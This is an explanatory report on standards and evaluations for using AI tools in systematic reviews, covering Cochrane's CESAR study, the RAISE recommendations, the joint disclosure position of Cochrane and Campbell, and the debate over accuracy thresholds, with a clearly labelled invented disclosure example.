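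*Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* proposes checking mainly where errors would matter most, including borderline studies and the main effect estimates from influential trials. This is a sensible use of limited time, but the system it discusses, Quicker, extracted numbers with a precision of only about 72%. At that rate, more than a quarter of the unchecked numbers would be wrong, so a team should check them all or extract them by hand.

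Software can run some checks on every entry. Confirming that each number appears in the paper doesn't catch misplaced results, and *Beyond fabrication* (2026) makes the same point about papers written by AI research agents. It also describes the GRIM test, which checks whether an average is possible for a given sample size. If 20 people answer a question on a whole-number scale, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so an average of 3.47 means that either the average or the sample size belongs to another group. The test can't detect errors in groups of more than about 100 people when averages have two decimal places, so it is useful for small pilots but not for most field trials.

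### Cochrane's CESAR study

Few teams can test several tools on real reviews, and existing tests are mostly small and out of date when published. The Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review Methods (CESAR) aims to test tools once for many reviewers. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol, which is based on the platform trial used in medicine. In that design, researchers test several treatments at once against one control group, dropping those that fail and adding new ones without starting again.

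CESAR compares AI tools with the conventional method, in which two trained people do each step independently. It tests the tools on abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction, both with human help and fully automated. One master protocol covers all the tools, with amendments for particular tasks. Because every tool is compared with the same human control, adding a tool doesn't mean paying people to repeat the control work. In *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, a presentation to the US National Academies, Gartlehner gives the sample as 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews and says that researchers will run the automatic versions ten times in one day to measure stability. They will also trace how errors affect the meta-analyses and certainty ratings. According to Cochrane, no earlier study has measured how errors by AI tools affect a review's conclusions.

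Developers submitted 48 tools. Cochrane dropped those that were unfinished, unaffordable or didn't cover the right tasks, then scored the remaining 18 using the developers' own information. It removed two of the top nine because they had no public evaluations. Its advisers ranked the remaining seven and chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, with the other five in reserve. The choice is not an endorsement, and nobody had yet tested the tools in use. Gartlehner declares that RTI International, where he holds a post, has owned a stake in Nested Knowledge since 2024, though he has no personal financial interest in it.

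The thresholds for dropping a tool come partly from a survey of what reviewers expect, because the field has no agreed standard. At an interim analysis, CESAR drops a screening tool if its measured sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%. This rule is much less strict than requiring 59 out of 59. A tool that finds 85 of 100 relevant records is dropped because its interval ends at 91%, but one that finds 17 of 20, also 85%, stays in because its interval reaches 97%. Review updates may add only a handful of new studies, so a tool could stay in CESAR without anyone having shown that its sensitivity is 95%.

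CESAR's rule for extraction may be stricter than people can meet. A tool fails if it finds less than 90% of the available items or makes major errors on more than 3%. In Gartlehner and colleagues' earlier study, human-only extraction found 86.5%, and Claude with a human check found 89.4%. Both would fail if CESAR measures sensitivity the same way. Comparing each tool with the human control, as CESAR also does, will be more informative than the thresholds.

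CESAR's reviews are all in health care, so it won't test tools on regression tables or ministry reports. But its design would transfer easily, and Cochrane encourages other teams to adapt the protocol. A development bank could run the same comparison on a few of its own review updates, with one human control for each tool it is considering.

Cochrane had planned interim analyses for the middle of 2026. On 16 September, Cochrane (2026) still expected findings later in the year. The University for Continuing Education Krems, which leads the study, lists 30 November as the project's end date. No results appear to be public yet.

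## What published standards require

Since 2024, several organisations have published rules on using AI in evidence reviews. They broadly agree on who is responsible and what a team should report, but none sets a general minimum accuracy for tools.

### The RAISE recommendations

Most of the other rules build on RAISE, the guidance that separates verification from validation. Members of Cochrane, Campbell and an international group on automating reviews started it, and more than 30 people took part. According to Thomas and Hair, the group ran a survey that received 164 responses, posted a first version in September 2024 and expanded it into three papers in the summer of 2025. The first paper sets out duties, the second covers building and evaluating tools, and the third covers choosing and using them. The fourth version came out in March 2026, according to Cochrane.

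| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Review authors | Take responsibility for the whole review, report AI use openly, follow legal and ethical rules |
| Researchers who study review methods | Test tools impartially, share data and methods, develop standards with developers |
| Organisations that produce reviews | Write clear rules on AI, support staff in following them, monitor how staff use AI |
| Tool developers | Publish how they built and tested the tool, where it works best, its limits and their own interests |

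One organisation can have several roles under RAISE. The World Bank produces evidence reviews and also develops ImpactAI, so it should publish how well ImpactAI works and where it fails. It has described how it validated ImpactAI but gave no scores.

### Deciding whether to use a tool

The third RAISE paper contains a "responsible handover framework", questions for a team to answer before it adopts a tool. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, list the questions in five groups. The last column of the table applies them to a review of field trials.

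| Group | Questions | In a review of field trials |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Does the tool's intended use match the task? Does it record the model version and prompts? | A tool built to find drug trials may not recognise a trial that assigned whole villages |
| Training and test data | Has the developer disclosed the data? Do they resemble the review's? Did the developer keep test data separate? | Tests on English medical journals say little about ministry reports |
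| Validation | Has anyone published a test that others could repeat? Is the score high enough? Could it change over time? | A score for screening abstracts doesn't cover extracting effects |
| Usability | Does the team have the skills? What do the tool, training and support cost? | Somebody must be able to tell the effect of an offer from the effect of taking part |
| Transparency and licences | Are the terms acceptable? Will the supplier train its models on uploaded files? | A ministry may not allow anyone to upload its unpublished evaluations |

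The answers lead to one of three outcomes. A team can proceed if strong evidence supports the tool for the intended use and its limits are known and manageable. It can proceed with mitigations if the tool is promising but the evidence has gaps, or if the team can monitor the risks. It should not proceed if nobody has validated the tool for that use, the developer discloses too little to judge it, or the team can't reduce the risks.

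In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng puts every tool based on a large language model in the middle category, because nobody fully understands how the models reach their answers. Flemyng's reasons to consider stopping include performance claims that rest only on the developer's own studies, terms that let the supplier train on a user's files with no way to opt out, and a developer who doesn't answer questions.

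Another reason is that nobody has published a validation in a relevant context. Most tests come from medicine, so a policy team that treated this as a ban could use almost no tools. It makes more sense for the team to test the tool on its own records, which the middle category allows.

Flemyng and Lenkewitz discuss a continuously updated review of public health measures against the effects of climate change, which a government has commissioned under time pressure. The team wants a tool to screen abstracts. If the tool performs well enough, it makes the decisions, flags disagreements and keeps an auditable record. Otherwise, it only makes suggestions and people decide. Under the framework, a team can therefore change how much it relies on a tool without ruling it out.

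### Which stages may use AI

RAISE also rates each use of AI at each stage of a review. The five ratings are "acceptable for use", "human verification required", "requires validation within the review", "exploratory and supplementary use" and "not acceptable for use". Cochrane has reproduced the ratings for the protocol and part of the search. For the later stages, the table below relies on Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*. Nested Knowledge sells one of the two tools in Cochrane's CESAR study and warns that its summary is its own interpretation.

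| Task | Position on language models |
|---|---|
| Framing the question, drafting the protocol | A person checks the whole output |
| Exploring the literature with a search agent | Acceptable, but not as the formal search |
| Finding studies for the review | Only as a supplement to a conventional search |
| Screening | Validate within the review |
| Extraction | Validate within the review |
| Risk of bias | Only as a supplement to human judgement, and validate within the review |
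| Pooling results across studies | Not acceptable |
| Writing code for a meta-analysis | Possible if the team documents the code and has the skills to check it |
| Interpreting or summarising findings across studies | Not recommended |

AutoSynthesis, the system that produced the meta-analysis on persuasion, follows the rule on pooling because ordinary code does the arithmetic, but it breaks the rule on interpretation because a language model writes the final report.

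The rating for extraction is ambiguous, which matters most to small reviews. Nested Knowledge takes it to mean that a team must either check every output or validate the tool. Flemyng also writes that teams using language models need to do either, though this may mean that the choice depends on the task. If either is enough, a team with few studies could check every output and skip validating the tool.

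### The joint position of Cochrane and Campbell

In November 2025, Cochrane, Campbell, the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence and JBI, an evidence organisation based at the University of Adelaide, published one position statement in four journals. The statement allows authors to use AI if they can demonstrate that this will not make the review less rigorous or sound (Flemyng et al., 2025). The same rules therefore apply to a Campbell review of a school programme and a Cochrane review of a drug.

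1. Decide on AI while writing the protocol, and put the plan there. The team should consider who will use the review, how much error they can tolerate and how to reduce the risk.
2. Justify each tool for this particular review. Published tests count for more the closer their subject is to the review's. A similar review that justified using the same tool can also serve as support. If doubt remains, the team may need to run a pilot.
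3. Keep people in charge of the process and responsible for the result.
4. Declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement. This includes decisions on eligibility, risk of bias, extracted data, synthesis and the certainty of evidence, as well as drafts of policy implications and plain-language summaries. Help with spelling, grammar or structure generally doesn't count, but the journal's own policy may differ.
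5. Report the tool's name, version and dates of use, its purpose, the evidence that it works, its limits, and any interest the team has in it. Where practical, the team should also publish its prompts, the model's outputs, and its data and code.
6. Check copyright, licensing, confidentiality and data protection.

Flemyng et al. leave authors and editors to decide what counts as a demonstration. Nine of the 13 people who signed the statement also worked on RAISE, so their support for RAISE is not independent.

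The statement is more favourable to AI in rapid reviews. A single person screening abstracts wrongly excludes about 13% of relevant studies, and Flemyng et al. suggest that using AI as a second reader could reduce this. If the model missed 10% and its mistakes were unrelated to the person's, the two together would miss 1.3%. Cochrane's methods groups have since published a separate statement on AI in rapid reviews. Cochrane has also added a subheading for AI disclosure to all its reviews.

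### What policy bodies ask

Policy bodies have published less, and most of it concerns evaluation in general. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, which assesses the Bank's own work, has written a guidance note with its counterpart at the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances rural projects. According to BetterEvaluation, a site that collects evaluation methods, the note sets criteria for judging AI and tests them on classifying, summarising and synthesising text.

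*Balancing Innovation and Rigor*, from the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, states that a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.60 may be enough for a first pass through the literature in a structured review, but that judging whether a group of projects met its targets requires higher scores. If 200 of 10,000 records are relevant, a tool with the lower scores returns 250 records, 150 of them relevant, and misses the other 50 relevant ones. That is a good start for someone who needs to know what kinds of studies exist, but a meta-analysis based on the same search would lack a quarter of the relevant records.

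*Navigating AI & Digitalization in M&E* (Glandon, 2026), a working draft for the Global Evaluation Initiative, advises evaluators to begin with the evidence they need and consider AI as one of several ways to get it. For evidence synthesis, Glandon sees a role for machine learning in screening, with people overseeing inclusion decisions and quality assessment. CGIAR, an agricultural research partnership, recommends in *Considerations and Practical Applications for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Evaluations* that evaluators discuss AI openly with whoever commissioned the work. This is useful for consultants, whose contracts may not specify who is responsible for a model's mistakes.

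The UK government does not appear to have published guidance specifically on AI in evidence reviews. The closest is a 2024 position statement from NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England. According to Zhao's *Beyond Automation*, NICE wants AI to augment human involvement, not replace it. The Innovation and Research Caucus, a research group, proposes guidelines for evaluators in *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025), but these are not government rules.

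In the United States, the National Academies are updating their 2011 standards for systematic reviews in health care. According to the National Academies' *Finding What Works in Health Care*, the committee must cover the appropriate use and human oversight of AI. It will also consider whether the standards suit rapid and living reviews. Thomas and Hair presented RAISE to the committee on 23 April 2026 and recommended that the new standards expect authors to take responsibility, show that AI doesn't compromise the review, report its use fully, and ensure that people oversee it. No final report appears to be public yet, so the 2011 standards, which predate large language models, still apply.

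### A complete disclosure statement

Flemyng et al. provide a template for describing AI use in a protocol. The statement below adapts it for a finished review of cash transfers and school enrolment. The review, the tool and all the figures are invented.

> We used Larkspur 4.2 (Larkspur Ltd), between 3 and 21 March 2026, to screen titles and abstracts and to extract effect estimates. We wrote the search, the risk-of-bias ratings and this report without AI, and an R script calculated and pooled the effect sizes. The search returned 31,000 records. Two people screened records in random order, without seeing the model's decisions, until they had found 124 relevant ones, which took 6,310 records. Our protocol allowed the model to miss at most two of these, and it missed two. This shows with 95% confidence that it finds at least 95% of the relevant records that people would find. The model then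 screened the other 24,690 records alone and rejected 21,800, and one person read the remaining 2,890. The model extracted 840 effect estimates from 52 journal articles. One person compared each estimate with its source table and corrected 31. Two people also extracted estimates from ten of the articles, chosen at random, without the model. They found 160, of which the model had missed 12, so we searched the tables of the other 42 articles for missing estimates and added 51. We extracted estimates from nine government reports by hand because the model had missed a third of the estimates in the reports we used to write our prompts. Our screening test can't detect studies that both people and the model missed. Only seven of the 124 relevant records were in languages other than English, so we don't know how well the model screens those. This may partly explain why we found few studies from French-speaking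 Africa. We paid for a standard subscription and have no other interest in Larkspur Ltd. Its terms forbid it to train models on our files. We extracted estimates from four further articles by hand because their licences didn't allow uploading. Our prompts, the model's decisions and our code are in the supplementary files.

Readers can use this statement to judge the review. Those who think a 5% loss is too high can see that the review may have had one, and those worried about French-speaking Africa know where to search again.

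Most systematic reviews follow PRISMA, a checklist of what authors should report. The University of Göttingen's *AI disclosure in systematic reviews and meta-analyses* recommends reporting each use of AI under the PRISMA item for the step it affected. Reviewers would then report the screening test under study selection and the extraction test under data collection.

### How often reviews comply

Compliance seems poor, though researchers have only begun to measure it. In *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews with explicit AI disclosure*, Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues examined 188 systematic reviews that had a dedicated AI statement. In 92% of them, the authors had used AI or other automation tools to write the manuscript. Bastounis and colleagues found that the reviews shared too little about their prompts and how people had checked the output.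 Only 42% referred to a protocol registered in advance, where the joint statement expects authors to justify their use of AI.

The sample included only reviews that declared AI use, so it can't show how many used AI without declaring it. The study appeared in February 2026, three months after the joint statement. That is too early to show whether the statement has changed anything.

*Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews* (2026) is a protocol for comparing health reviews that report using AI with similar reviews that don't, with results planned for mid-2027. Its researchers point out that PRISMA and AMSTAR 2, a widely used checklist for judging the quality of reviews, don't record details such as the model version or the prompts. They have drafted an index that scores reviews on six items: the tool, its version or date, the review stages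 that used it, the prompts and settings, human oversight, and data protection and ethics.

The invented statement would score on all six items. A sentence like "we used AI to help with screening and take full responsibility for the content" would score only on the item for stage. The draft index has no item for evidence that the tool works, so a review could get full marks after using a tool that missed half the relevant studies, as long as it described the tool and the checks. Anyone who commissions reviews should ask for the tool's test results separately.

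### How good is good enough

Thomas and Hair told the National Academies committee that reviewers have no agreed standard for how well a tool must perform, or for how certain a team must be of its performance. One view is that the field should agree on fixed thresholds, and another is that the requirement should depend on the consequences of an error.

Flemyng argues that defined thresholds make decisions transparent and consistent and protect review methods from gradual decline. Setting a threshold in advance also makes it harder for a team that has already paid for a tool to decide that finding 88% of studies is enough. With a common threshold, commissioners could compare reviews, and developers would know what to aim for. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of 253 people who produce reviews and guidelines,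 in which the main barrier to using automation tools was not knowing how well they performed. Common thresholds would help with this if developers published comparable tests.

But a fixed threshold counts all errors equally, even when their effects differ greatly. In the earlier screening example, a tool with 95% sensitivity could leave the average effect almost unchanged or raise it by a third, depending on which studies it missed. A threshold can also be higher than people achieve, as CESAR's rule for extraction may be. Accounts of that rule differ too, as Flemyng gives the minimum share of available items that a tool must extract as 92%, not 90%.

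The World Bank and IFAD evaluators set their requirements by context. *What level of automation is “good enough”?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) proposes three levels of automation for data extraction, depending on how complex the data are and how much harm an error could do. Under the joint statement, authors should also consider who will use the review and how much error its conclusions can tolerate.

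Judging errors by how much they change the result has its own weaknesses. A team can't tell how much the studies it missed would have changed the result, because it hasn't read them. It can also persuade itself after a poor test result that the errors don't matter.

In AJMC's *Who Gets to Decide the Gold Standard in AI-Systematic Literature Reviews* (2026), Tulane University professor Lizheng Shi suggests a third approach, which is to judge a review mainly by whether its process is credible and transparent, since reviewers already tolerate some human error. Transparency is necessary, but a team can clearly describe a tool that works badly, and readers will notice only if the description includes a measured error rate.

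The best solution for now is to base the threshold on the consequences of errors and write it into the protocol before testing. A team preparing a first briefing might accept a sensitivity of 75%, while a team pooling effects might require 95%, with a stricter limit for errors in standard errors than in publication years. Flemyng also recommends setting thresholds before the test. Reviewers would still disagree about the numbers, but readers could see which threshold each team had chosen and whether its tool had met it.

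### Predicted results

None of these standards appears to deal with forecasts or simulated participants. The RAISE ratings follow the stages of an ordinary review, and predicting a result isn't one of them. The closest rule is against using language models to synthesise results across studies. It would arguably cover a forecast that a team adds to a pooled estimate, because the model draws on whatever earlier studies it has seen. It's less clear whether the rule covers a forecast reported on a separate line.

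A team that publishes a forecast can extend the disclosure statement to cover it. The statement should give the model and its training cut-off date, the exact question, the number of runs and the full range of the predictions. It should also give the model's measured error on similar studies and list the studies in the review whose results were public before the cut-off date. Without that list, readers can't tell how much of the forecast repeats evidence the review has already counted.
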